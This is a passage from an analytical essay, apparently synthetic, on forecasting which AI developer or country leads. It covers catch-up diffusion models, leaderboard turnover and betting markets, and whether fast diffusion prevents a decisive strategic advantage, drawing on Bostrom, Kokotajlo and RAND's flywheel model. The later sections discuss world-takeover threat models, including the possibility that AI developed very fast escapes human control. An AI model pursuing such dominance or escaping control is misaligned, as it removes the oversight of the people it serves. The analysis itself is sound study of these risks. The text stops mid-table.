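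Here v is ν − a, the difference between the two sides' own research speeds, and "the stronger side" means the one whose own research is faster. G is positive when the stronger side leads and negative when it is behind. The term σdW adds random changes to the gap, with a standard deviation of σ over a month. For example, a training run might go unexpectedly well or fail.

In this model, whichever side is behind learns from the one ahead, whereas in Gan's model diffusion stops if the follower overtakes. *New Demand Economics* (2025) makes the same assumption as this model about productivity in two sectors of an economy, where the sector that is behind catches up towards the other at a rate δ. The assumption is reasonable for AI to the extent that developers publish their methods or weights, since a stronger developer can also read a weaker rival's papers.

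This equation describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and *Functional quantization-based stratified sampling methods* (2010) gives the formulas used here. In the long run, the gap follows a bell curve with mean v/δ and standard deviation σ/√(2δ). The correlation between the gap today and the gap t months later is e^(−δt).

Economists have used long-run distributions like this one to study which firm leads. *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion* (2021) models two firms, one of which has lower research costs. The firm with lower costs leads 82% of the time, trails 4% of the time and is level with its rival the rest of the time.

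The table uses v = 0.6 and σ = 2, which are chosen rather than estimated. With these values, the stronger side gains 0.6 months of progress on its rival each month through research alone, and a typical month's luck moves the gap by about two months of progress, a large amount. When δ is 0.1, the average lead is six months, close to the current lag of China's best models.

| Share of the gap closed each month (δ) | Average lead (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Chance that the stronger side leads | Chance that its lead exceeds 9 months | Correlation of today's gap with the gap a year later |
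|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 | 10 | 99.9% | 98% | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 6.3 | 97% | 68% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 4.5 | 91% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.6 | 78% | 0.3% | 0.03 |

The numbers come from a bell curve. For example, when δ = 0.1, the average lead is 6 months and the standard deviation is about 4.5 months. A lead of zero is 1.34 standard deviations below the average, so 91% of the curve lies above it. A lead of nine months is 0.67 standard deviations above the average, so 25% of the curve lies above it.

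### Who leads, and by how much

Faster diffusion shrinks the average lead proportionally more than it shrinks the effect of luck. If δ quadruples, the average lead falls to a quarter but its standard deviation only halves. The average lead is then half as many standard deviations above zero, so the weaker side needs less luck to get in front.

A forecaster who knows all the numbers in the model will therefore predict the leader less accurately when diffusion is faster. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.001 at the slowest rate of diffusion to 0.17 at the fastest, still better than the 0.25 she would get by always forecasting 50%.

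Measured in months, her forecasts of the size of the lead will be more accurate. The standard deviation falls from 10 months to 2.6, so her typical error falls by about three quarters. But relative to the average lead, the standard deviation rises from a third to about 1.3, so she would find it harder to say whether the lead will be twice as large as expected.

Very fast diffusion also makes it less meaningful to ask who leads. The two sides are within a month of each other 7% of the time when δ is 0.1, and 23% of the time when it is 0.3. Benchmarks can't reliably separate models that close together.

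Whether the stronger side will lead by more than nine months is hardest to forecast at intermediate rates of diffusion. It almost certainly will if diffusion is very slow, and almost certainly won't if diffusion is very fast. Uncertainty peaks when the average lead is exactly nine months, which happens at a δ of about 0.067. The expected Brier score for this question is 0.02 at the slowest rate in the table, then 0.22, 0.19 and 0.003 as diffusion gets faster.

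Whether faster diffusion makes a large lead harder to forecast therefore depends on how fast diffusion already is. The lag of open models has fallen from more than a year to about six months. If faster diffusion caused all of that fall, it would correspond roughly to raising δ from 0.05 to 0.1. The chance of a lead above nine months would have dropped from 68% to 25%, but forecasters would be almost as uncertain as before, because uncertainty peaks between those two values. Any further increase in diffusion would make a large lead easier to rule out.

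The 0.3% in the last row is the least reliable figure in the table. It comes from the far tail of a bell curve, but AI advances through releases, some of which are much larger jumps than usual. A single breakthrough that the leader kept secret could produce a nine-month lead, so such leads could be far more common than the bell curve implies.

### Forecasting from today's gap

The last column of the table shows that when δ is 0.3, today's gap has almost no correlation with the gap a year later. A forecaster can still do well by predicting the long-run average instead of relying on today's gap, because the gap always stays close to that average.

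*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) derives the variance of a forecast that starts from a known position. If today's gap is known, the variance of the gap t months from now is (σ²/2δ)(1 − e^(−2δt)). For a forecast one year ahead, the standard deviation is 6.2 months when δ is 0.02, and falls to 5.3, 4.3 and 2.6 months at the faster rates. So faster catch-up makes the size of the lead easier to forecast, even for someone who already knows today's gap.

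Knowing today's gap also changes how much diffusion affects forecasts of the leader. Suppose the stronger side is six months ahead now. The chance that it still leads in a year is 96% at the slowest rate of diffusion, and 95%, 92% and 79% at successively faster rates. Across the three slowest rates, the chance falls by only four points, compared with nine in the table. The rest of the decline in the table occurs because slow diffusion lets the stronger side build a lead of a year or more, which luck can rarely overturn.

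The results also change if neither side is stronger, which may be a better description of the top American firms. With v at zero, each firm leads half the time in the long run, however fast diffusion is, so a forecaster can use only today's gap to predict who will lead. A firm six months ahead has a 78% chance of leading in a year at the slowest rate of diffusion and a 53% chance at the fastest. A one-month lead is more usual among these firms, and it gives a chance between 50% and 55% at every rate, so slowing diffusion would do very little to help a forecaster choose between Google and OpenAI.

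### If diffusion changes effort or luck

All these calculations hold v and σ fixed while δ changes, but in practice faster diffusion could change both. The chance that the stronger side leads depends only on v/(σ√δ). As δ rises, the leader therefore becomes harder to forecast unless v/σ grows at least as fast as √δ, whether because v rises or because σ falls.

The next table raises δ from 0.1 to 0.3 and changes v or σ at the same time.

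| Case | δ | v | σ | Standard deviation (months) | Chance that the stronger side leads | Chance that its lead exceeds 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 4.5 | 91% | 25% |
| Only diffusion changes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 78% | 0.3% |
| Research advantage halves | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.6 | 65% | 0.1% |
| Research advantage grows | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.6 | 90% | 1.4% |
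| Luck matters less | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 91% | under 0.01% |
| Luck matters more | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.9 | 70% | 3.5% |

Research on competition between ordinary firms gives some reasons to expect v to fall. *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism* models firms that invest to outdo a competitor. In the model, faster diffusion reduces every innovating firm's effort, because whoever gets ahead expects to lose the advantage sooner. Firms that are level with each other, which have the most to gain from pulling ahead, cut back the most. AI developers might likewise stop paying for expensive training runs that rivals could distil within months. If the stronger developer cut back more than the weaker one, v would fall.

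The weaker side may also try harder. Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) argues that when diffusion weakens, followers fall further behind and become discouraged. If the reverse is also true, faster diffusion would encourage followers to invest, which raises a and lowers v. *Ten Facts* instead predicts that followers also cut their effort when diffusion speeds up. The difference probably arises because its model never lets a firm fall more than one step behind, so followers are never far enough behind to become discouraged. Under either account v could fall, which would make the leader even harder to forecast than in the basic case.

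This literature more directly supports the result about the size of the lead. In the model in *Ten Facts*, faster diffusion reduces the share of industries with a clear leader. *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023) fits a richer model to the American economy and finds that weaker diffusion from frontier firms to laggards played the dominant role in the trends it studies. This evidence covers the whole economy over several decades, so it is only a loose guide to a handful of AI developers.

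There are also reasons to expect v to rise. A leader that sees its rivals close behind may spend more on research to get away from them, and its government may help. More generally, effort can depend on the size of the gap. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) examines whether the leader or the laggard works harder, and finds that the gap tends to move in the direction that increases the two firms' combined profit. If having a lead sped up the leader more than diffusion sped up the follower, the lead would keep growing rather than settle at a resting gap.

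The effect of luck could also grow or shrink. Luck changes the gap only when it differs between the two sides, so any luck they share cancels out. If two developers have equally variable luck with a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1 − r. Raising r from zero to two thirds would cut σ from 2 to 1.15, just enough to cancel the effect of tripling δ on the chance that the stronger side leads. That could happen if rivals copied each other's methods so closely that they tended to succeed and fail together.

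*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* gives a reason not to take this for granted. It treats whether developers can converge in overall performance without converging in their strengths and weaknesses as an open empirical question. Developers with similar scores but different strengths probably also make different technical bets, so their luck would remain largely separate. Faster diffusion might even raise σ if it came in bursts, for example because a thief stole a closed model's weights or a government suddenly cut off access to chips.

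The results also depend on the assumption that the stronger side copies when it is behind. If it learned nothing from a weaker rival, it could recover from bad luck only through its own research. Its chance of leading would then be 88% instead of 91% when δ is 0.1, and 67% instead of 78% when δ is 0.3. Faster diffusion would therefore make the leader harder to forecast by more than it does when the stronger side copies.

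When diffusion is three times as fast, the chance that the stronger side leads ranges from 65% to 91% across the cases in the second table, so the effect on forecasts of who leads could be large or zero. But the chance of a lead above nine months falls from 25% to 3.5% or less in every case. To keep the size of the lead as uncertain as it was before diffusion sped up, σ would have to rise from 2 to about 3.5, so a typical month's luck would equal about three and a half months of progress.

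## Is it getting harder to say which firm or country will be ahead?

The leading country is still easy to predict a few months ahead, the leading firm is less so, and the leading AI model is hard to predict. More developers now have AI models close to the best one. When competition is modeled with random luck, closer rivals usually make the leader harder to forecast. But the available rankings and betting prices don't clearly show that the leading firm has become harder to predict.

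### Seventeen models, three firms

Epoch AI has counted how often the top model on its Capabilities Index changes. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead in that period, at 98 days.

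The change looks more like a single break in early 2024 than a continuing trend. By Epoch's dates and scores, the models that took the lead from June 2025 onwards kept it for 58, 61, 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days. The latest leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, had been ahead for more than two months by the end of June 2026.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times". The race was less open than this sounds, because all 17 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and often one OpenAI model replaced another. Between 10 June 2025 and the end of June 2026, OpenAI led on all but 23 days, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

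A forecaster who predicted every day from 10 June 2025 that the leading model would still lead 90 days later would have been wrong every time. If she had instead predicted that the leading firm would still lead, she would have been right about 84% of the time. Models lost the lead quickly mostly because OpenAI released new ones so often, so their short time in the lead is a poor guide to how hard it was to predict the leading firm.

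These figures rely on hindsight, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. It also counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. In the scores Epoch published in May 2026, Google briefly retook the lead in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the later scores used here put that model 0.8 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two weeks earlier. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but Epoch's later scores put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 0.3 points. Nobody could have forecast these reversals by studying the firms, because they came from changes in Epoch's estimates.

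Whether a forecast of the leader turns out right also depends on the ranking used. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 led from 7 August to 7 October 2025. But Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that a betting market on who would lead at the end of that August resolved in Google's favour. The market used LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

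### A more crowded field

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, by Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen, uses LM Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. As in chess, the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one model beats the other. On the usual scale, voters should prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

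Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, over the twentieth by 61%, and over the fiftieth by 66%. Part of this decline could be because the top developers released more models, which filled the places behind the leader. But the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also rose, to 2.4 times its earlier level.

Smaller margins should make upsets more common if developers' luck varies as much as before. In a hypothetical example, a rival trails the leader by 100 points, and luck in the next round of releases typically moves the margin by 50 points in either direction. The rival has about a 2% chance of passing the leader. If the margin shrinks by 53%, to 47 points, the chance rises to about 17%.

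However, the leader's margin over second place matters more for predicting who will lead than its margin over tenth. The top firms could have been as close to each other in 2024 as they are now, with a larger gap between them and the rest. If so, crowding would add firms with a small chance of leading but wouldn't make it much harder to choose among the favourites.

Some of the narrowing may also come from how people vote. When two models both answer an everyday question well, voters can't reliably tell which is better, so the models' ratings converge even if one is much stronger on hard tasks. This would help explain why Epoch's index shows no similar narrowing between open and closed models since 2023.

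Developers' models have different strengths. Raman and colleagues measured how each developer's best model did in eight categories after allowing for its overall strength. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively good at following instructions and handling long queries, while those from Google and Meta were relatively good at creative writing. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the relative strength or weakness lasted through every quarter. A forecast of who will be best at a particular kind of work can therefore use information that an overall ranking leaves out.

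### How quickly developers fix their weaknesses

In the same study, Raman and colleagues examined 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each category, they compared how far the old model trailed the best rival with how much the new model improved on the old one. They allowed for each developer's usual rate of improvement in the category and for general changes in the category each quarter. For every 10 points further behind the old model was, the new model improved by an extra 4.8 points, which gives their catch-up coefficient of 0.48.

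If a developer's model trails the best rival by 40 points in coding and 20 in creative writing, its next model should improve by about 10 points more in coding than in creative writing, other things being equal. This is 0.48 times the 20-point difference between the two gaps.

Random error could produce some of this effect. If voters happen to underrate the old model, its gap looks too large, and the new model then seems to improve more than it did. The 0.48 already includes a correction for such errors. As a further check, the researchers split 116,257 head-to-head votes into random halves and compared the ratings from each half. The models were the same in both halves, so any apparent catching up had to come from random error. It was about 0.1, which is too small to explain the result.

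The 0.48 figure differs from δ in Gan's model, which is the share of a gap that a follower closes each month by copying. It covers one replacement of a developer's top model, and these replacements came more than three months apart on average. It also doesn't isolate copying. When the researchers separated a developer's own weakness in a category from its rival's strength, only the weakness clearly predicted improvement in the next model. If the old model was 10 points worse than usual in a category, the new one was only 3.6 points worse.

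That result counts against reading the coefficient as direct evidence of diffusion, because a better leader should give followers more to copy. But it doesn't rule diffusion out, because the comparison removes general changes from quarter to quarter and would therefore miss a breakthrough that improved every follower's models at once. Raman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether competition on leaderboards causes the convergence, because competition and the models develop together.

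Catching up may have become faster. The coefficient was 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for 2026, a larger difference than statistical uncertainty would readily explain. If this continues, a lead that depends on rivals neglecting a category will last for fewer releases. Faster catch-up needn't make the overall leader less predictable, since the leading firm can fix its own weaknesses in the same way.

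### What betting markets expect

Prediction markets show more directly how uncertain people are about the next leader. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) describes one on Kalshi, an American exchange. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if a given company's model ranks first on LM Arena on 31 December 2026, and nothing otherwise. A price of 66 cents implies a probability of about 66%.

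Polymarket runs similar markets for the end of each month. Mousterou (2025) recorded its prices for January 2025. The 2026 prices come from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* and *Which company has best AI model end of July?*. The last column of the table gives the expected squared error, summed over all the companies, if the prices are the true probabilities. As before, it would be 0.5 for two evenly matched firms and 0.9 for ten.

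| Source | Date of price | Date forecast | Favourite | Second | Expected total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousterou | 3 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Google, 83% | OpenAI, 13% | 0.29 |
| Polymarket | 17 May 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic, 70% | Google, 21% | 0.47 |
| Polymarket | 14 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 | Anthropic, 84% | Google, 8% | 0.29 |
| Lance! | 14 August 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, 66% | OpenAI, 15% | 0.53 |

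Traders in June 2026 were as confident about the leader nearly seven weeks ahead as traders in January 2025 had been about the leader four weeks ahead. This is not what one would expect if the leading firm had become much harder to predict. But four prices are very few, and the July 2026 price came from a market with only about $107,000 of trading. By contrast, traders had put about $31 million into Polymarket's market for the end of 2025, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*

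Prices that strongly favour one firm can also be wrong. In the August 2025 market that Google won, some traders paid between 16 and 52 cents for OpenAI contracts that ended up worthless. One result is weak evidence about accuracy, because a 50% favourite should lose half the time. A useful test would compare many prices from a month or more ahead with the eventual winners. If favourites priced at 80% won 60% of the time, it would take about 16 monthly markets to distinguish the difference from chance. It would take more if the same firm tended to win several months in a row, because each month would then add less new information.

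Some of the uncertainty in these markets has little to do with AI capability. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the August 2025 market would have settled a tie by alphabetical order, so Google would have beaten OpenAI or xAI. The market also depended on the ranking at noon on a single day, so a firm that had the best model for most of the year could have lost to a rival that released a slightly better one that morning.

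Release timing explains much of a disagreement between traders and experts over another Kalshi market, on who will top the coding ranking on the LiveBench benchmark at the end of 2026. Traders gave Anthropic a chance of nearly 60% in late August, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight experts gave it 35%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model at the time. But OpenAI had not yet released a coding-specialised version of GPT-5.6, and seven of the eight experts thought this was the factor most likely to change the race.

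Even the panel gave only a 9.5% chance that a company outside Kalshi's list would win. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had ever led that ranking, and the same three firms have led Epoch's index since GPT-4. The crowding that Raman and colleagues found has so far brought more firms close to first place, but none of these other firms has led either ranking.

### Does leading the ranking bring users?

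A firm can lead in capability without dominating the market, and its users may stay after it loses the lead. Raman and colleagues examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. They measured concentration by calculating an "effective number" of companies, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each company's share of usage. If four companies have equal shares, the effective number is four. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 1.9.

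Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose to 2.7 times its starting level. Users still preferred top models, and those within 150 points of the LM Arena leader accounted for 70% of usage, but the number of models in that group kept growing. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and its users may be the least loyal because it makes switching easy. Some of its traffic also goes through software that chooses a model automatically.

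The spread of usage fits the research on ordinary firms described earlier. *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism*, by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, links slower diffusion to rising market concentration, so faster diffusion among AI developers should divide the market among more firms. The comparison is loose, partly because established firms in most industries don't face a new generation of products every few months. It also doesn't show which AI firm will gain or lose users.

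In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong considers a claim that the best model's lead on Epoch's index has shrunk from 26% to 6%. If so, he argues, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero, so they depend on where its scale starts. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, agrees that the leaders' advantage is shrinking. But he told Fast Company Middle East, in *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, that people would still choose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for important work. If he is right, the leading suppliers of high-stakes AI may be easier to predict than the top model on a leaderboard.

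### Why the country is easier to predict

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind and never less than four. The top American firms often pass each other by a point or less, so a little luck can change which of them leads, but closing a gap of several months would take much more.

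The United States also has several firms that could lead. If OpenAI falls behind, Anthropic or Google can take its place, and the United States still leads. China would lead only if one of its developers got ahead of every American one.

Betting prices imply that the leading country is easier to forecast than the leading firm. In the May 2026 market, four American firms had a combined chance of about 99% of leading at the end of June. A forecaster who trusted those prices would expect a total squared error of about 0.02 for the country, compared with 0.47 for the firm.

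As with Kimi K3, first impressions of Z.ai's GLM-5 made the two countries look closer than they were. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, within a week of Claude Opus 4.6. It scored about nine points lower than Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index, although Fast Company Middle East called it an "Opus-like" model.

Rankings based on votes show a closer contest between the two countries. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, Chinese models have reached the top five on LM Arena, but by July 2026 none had taken and held first place. However, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found American and Chinese models trading places at the top of performance rankings several times. Both accounts could be true if the Chinese leads were brief or occurred on other rankings. Epoch's record deserves more weight because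 it combines over 50 benchmarks. If public benchmarks overstate the abilities of Chinese models, the true American lead is larger than that record shows.

It is harder to predict whether a Chinese model will ever top a major ranking than whether one will be on top on a given date. If a Chinese model had a 3% chance of leading in any given month, and the months were independent, the chance of one leading at least once in two years would be about 52%. State of AI has predicted that a Chinese laboratory will overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard. This could easily happen even if the United States remains the likely leader in any particular month.

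The forecast of which country will lead is most vulnerable to events that affect all American developers at once. According to 商傳媒, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June 2026, and the model did not return until 1 July. Other American firms could keep the country ahead in the meantime, but if the government stopped all of them from advancing, the American lead would last only until Chinese developers caught up. Forecasting how long that would take is much harder than reading a leaderboard, because it depends on both government policy and China's progress over a longer period.

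## Does fast diffusion rule out lasting dominance?

Fast diffusion makes lasting dominance less likely but does not rule it out. If rivals reach each new level of capability within months, the leader has little time to turn its advantage into permanent control. But this assumes that leads tend to shrink. If being ahead speeds up the leader more than copying speeds up its rivals, a lead of a few months will grow. Nobody yet knows whether this will happen with advanced AI.

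### Why close rivals make dominance unlikely

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, whether or not the holder chooses to.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, sets out Bostrom's reasoning and objects to much of it. Bostrom's argument depends on how a developer's lead compares with the time AI takes to go from human level to far above it. If that takes weeks, a developer six months ahead will finish before the second one starts. If it takes ten years, a developer six months behind will go through it at nearly the same time as the leader.

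Bostrom also gave reasons why diffusion might be slow when it matters most. Human organisations lose secrets partly because their members have their own interests, but an AI system whose parts all share one goal would have no disloyal members. A rival that discovered the leader's method would also need time to switch to it.

Wu replies that a follower can make its own discoveries instead of copying the leader. It also only needs to build something that stops the leader from taking over, which usually takes less time than matching everything the leader can do. For example, the United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not take over the world. This is weak evidence, because the United States may have been able to do more with its monopoly than it chose to.

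Bostrom later considered what would happen if AI developers shared their algorithms and code. They would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them could build systems near the frontier, and any one of them would be less likely to monopolise the benefits. But he also thought openness could help a small group win. If everyone works from the same shared ideas, a small team might win by adding the last one needed.

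Suppose one developer has 100 researchers and twenty others have 10 each. If development is closed, each developer has to make every discovery itself, which favours large teams. If the chance of winning is proportional to the square of a team's size, the large developer wins 83% of the time. If development is open and the chance is proportional to size, it wins 33% of the time. Openness makes the winner harder to predict, but the winner could still dominate if the last discovery gives it a large lead.

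*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains why such a lead may be hard to get. The lead might also have to be large, since an actor with AI at capability level 30 might be able to dominate an actor at level 15 but not one at level 29.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe how rivals could stay close to the leader. A state that can't keep up could steal the leader's model. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers, and that reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. A state that expected to be dominated might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

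Theft may do less to equalise capabilities than it first appears. A stolen model gives the thief only the leader's current capability, so the thief would have to keep stealing to keep up with a fast-moving leader. AI might also improve security faster than it improves hacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of their points conclusive.

If a decisive advantage requires a two-year lead, the model of catching up without feedback supports a confident forecast that several powers will control advanced AI. When 10% of the gap closes each month, the stronger side's lead exceeds two years about 0.003% of the time. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from the far tail of a bell curve, but dominance would still be very unlikely if the model is roughly right.

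### What a lead would buy

Even a large lead in AI might not bring military dominance. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the first state to build AGI would gain less from it than many people expect. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single successful strike could cause intolerable damage. A rational government would therefore almost never try to disarm a nuclear rival, no matter how good its own AI was.

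Armies also adapt to each other. In Ukraine, both sides answered the spread of drones with jamming and simple netting. An AI could find the cheapest way through a well-prepared defence, but the attack would still be expensive, and the attacker would have to keep replacing lost equipment. Cyberattacks are the most plausible exception, but Weisiger notes that an AI has no reliable way into systems physically cut off from networks.

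These arguments apply best to states with nuclear weapons and modern armed forces. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced militaries and the rest, so it could help a few powers dominate many weaker states without letting any of those powers dominate the others. He acknowledges that AGI might lead to weapons nobody can now predict. If such a weapon could reliably find hidden nuclear forces, the most important part of his argument would be much weaker.

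### How gradual progress could still produce a winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts that AI will probably progress without sudden jumps, with many projects advancing at once. He still gives at least a 30% chance that one project will be able to take over the world if it chooses to.

His argument is an analogy with the Industrial Revolution. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, a lead of between three years and about four months would give as much advantage as a 30-year lead would have given then.

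By this arithmetic, today's lag of about six months would be decisive only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo says a six-month lead would be equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years, but at 10 to 100 times the speed it would be equivalent to 5 to 50 years. His conclusion could still hold at the upper end of that range, but it is much less likely to hold at the lower end, where the leader would need a three-year lead.

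The analogy also relies on wars fought before states had nuclear arsenals. A battleship 30 years out of date is useless against a modern one, but an equally outdated nuclear missile can still destroy a city. So a lead that would have been decisive in 1910 might not be now.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that a project can lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. In the model, each project keeps some innovations private and publishes the rest. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most private innovations is ahead.

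In an invented example, one project makes 12 innovations a month and each of its nine rivals makes 10. If every project publishes half of its innovations, the leader gains access to 57 a month, of which 51 are public and 6 are its own secrets. Each rival gains access to 56. The leader's lead over each rival grows by one innovation a month, although it makes less than an eighth of all the innovations. If the leader stops publishing but its rivals don't, it still gains 57 while each rival gains only 50, so its lead grows by seven a month.

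Rivals could respond by forming a coalition that withholds its work from the leader. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to organise, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would amount to one large project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage.

The answer depends mainly on whether secrets leak faster when research speeds up. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions will be much the same as before. He points out that Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States.

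Recent experience is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view, since open models' lag behind the frontier shrank while frontier progress was speeding up. But leading developers were selling access to their best models at the time, and rivals could train on the outputs. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and use their best systems in private, so rivals would no longer have those outputs to train on.

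### When AI speeds up AI research

The usual reason to expect a sudden large lead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and the resulting systems improve it further. The effect on the lead would depend on whether everyone's research sped up or only the leader's.

Suppose AI makes research four times as fast for both sides, and the follower stays six months behind. At the recent pace of Epoch's index, a six-month lag is a gap of 7.5 points. If the index rose four times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of 30 points, almost four times the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lag that used to be harmless could become dangerous, but the gap would then stop growing, as in the model without feedback.

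The gap can keep growing only if the leader's advantage in research speed increases with its lead. If diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month and the follower is six months behind, the leader's better AI would have to give it an extra research advantage of more than 60% of its normal speed. At 30% a month, that figure would have to exceed 180%.

These thresholds are high compared with the speedup from today's AI tools, but not compared with some forecasts for automated research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that fully automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. If only the leader had automated its research, its software progress would be 200% faster even at the low end of that range. The leader would keep this advantage until the follower automated too, perhaps within months, so the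 outcome would depend on how far the leader got in that time.

Public test scores can't show whether such feedback has begun. The frontier's acceleration in 2024 could reflect AI helping with research, but it also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A capability gap that kept widening because the leader was ahead would be clearer evidence of feedback, but Epoch's estimates of the gap between open and closed models are too uncertain to show whether that gap has widened. Public scores also leave out any models that developers use only internally, where the effect would appear first.

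An intelligence explosion might leave no person or state in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a leader has a decisive advantage only if it can direct its own AI, which they expect to be harder when development is very fast. A forecaster who raises her probability of an intelligence explosion should therefore raise both her probability of a single dominant power and her probability that no human actor ends up in control.

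### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Dominance could also come from the economy. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time, barring a large outside shock. The leader need not coerce anyone, and Sytsma leaves open whether it could turn its wealth into military or political dominance.

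His model has two blocs and follows three gaps between them: the quality of their technology (T), how widely they deploy AI in their economies (D), and their hardware (H). All three are logarithms of the ratio between the blocs, so zero means that they are level. When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, two equations determine whether the lead grows:

dT/dt = βD − pT

dD/dt = ρT − qD

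The technology gap fades at rate p as knowledge spreads, and the deployment gap fades at rate q as the follower adopts AI. But the leader learns from wider deployment how to improve its technology (β), and better technology leads to wider deployment (ρ). Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. If p and q are positive, the lead grows whenever βρ exceeds pq.

Suppose both gaps would fade on their own at a rate of 0.2 a year, which halves them in about three and a half years. Then p and q are both 0.2, and pq is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, so the lead shrinks. If knowledge spreads just as fast but β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and in the long run the lead grows by about 10% a year.

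A second feedback loop operates when a shortage of chips, data centres or energy limits deployment. The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology. If μ is the strength of the link from income to hardware and r is the rate at which the hardware gap fades, the lead grows when βμ > p(r − μ), at least when capital adjusts quickly. A shortage that limits the leader at first can therefore make it harder for the follower to catch up later.

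The third route is self-reinforcing AI research, which makes p negative. The technology gap then grows by itself, and in Sytsma's model the other forces can't stop it at any realistic strength.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. He counted the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

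Between 39% and 62% of runs reached that level, depending on the head start and the speed of capital. The median times in the table come from Sytsma's shorter account of the work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The last column shows how often the follower prevented the 100-fold gap by making a strong effort to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware, starting when the leader was five times as rich.

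| What drove the lead | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap | Median time | Prevented by a strong, late response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing AI research | 1,942 | about 10 years | 12% |
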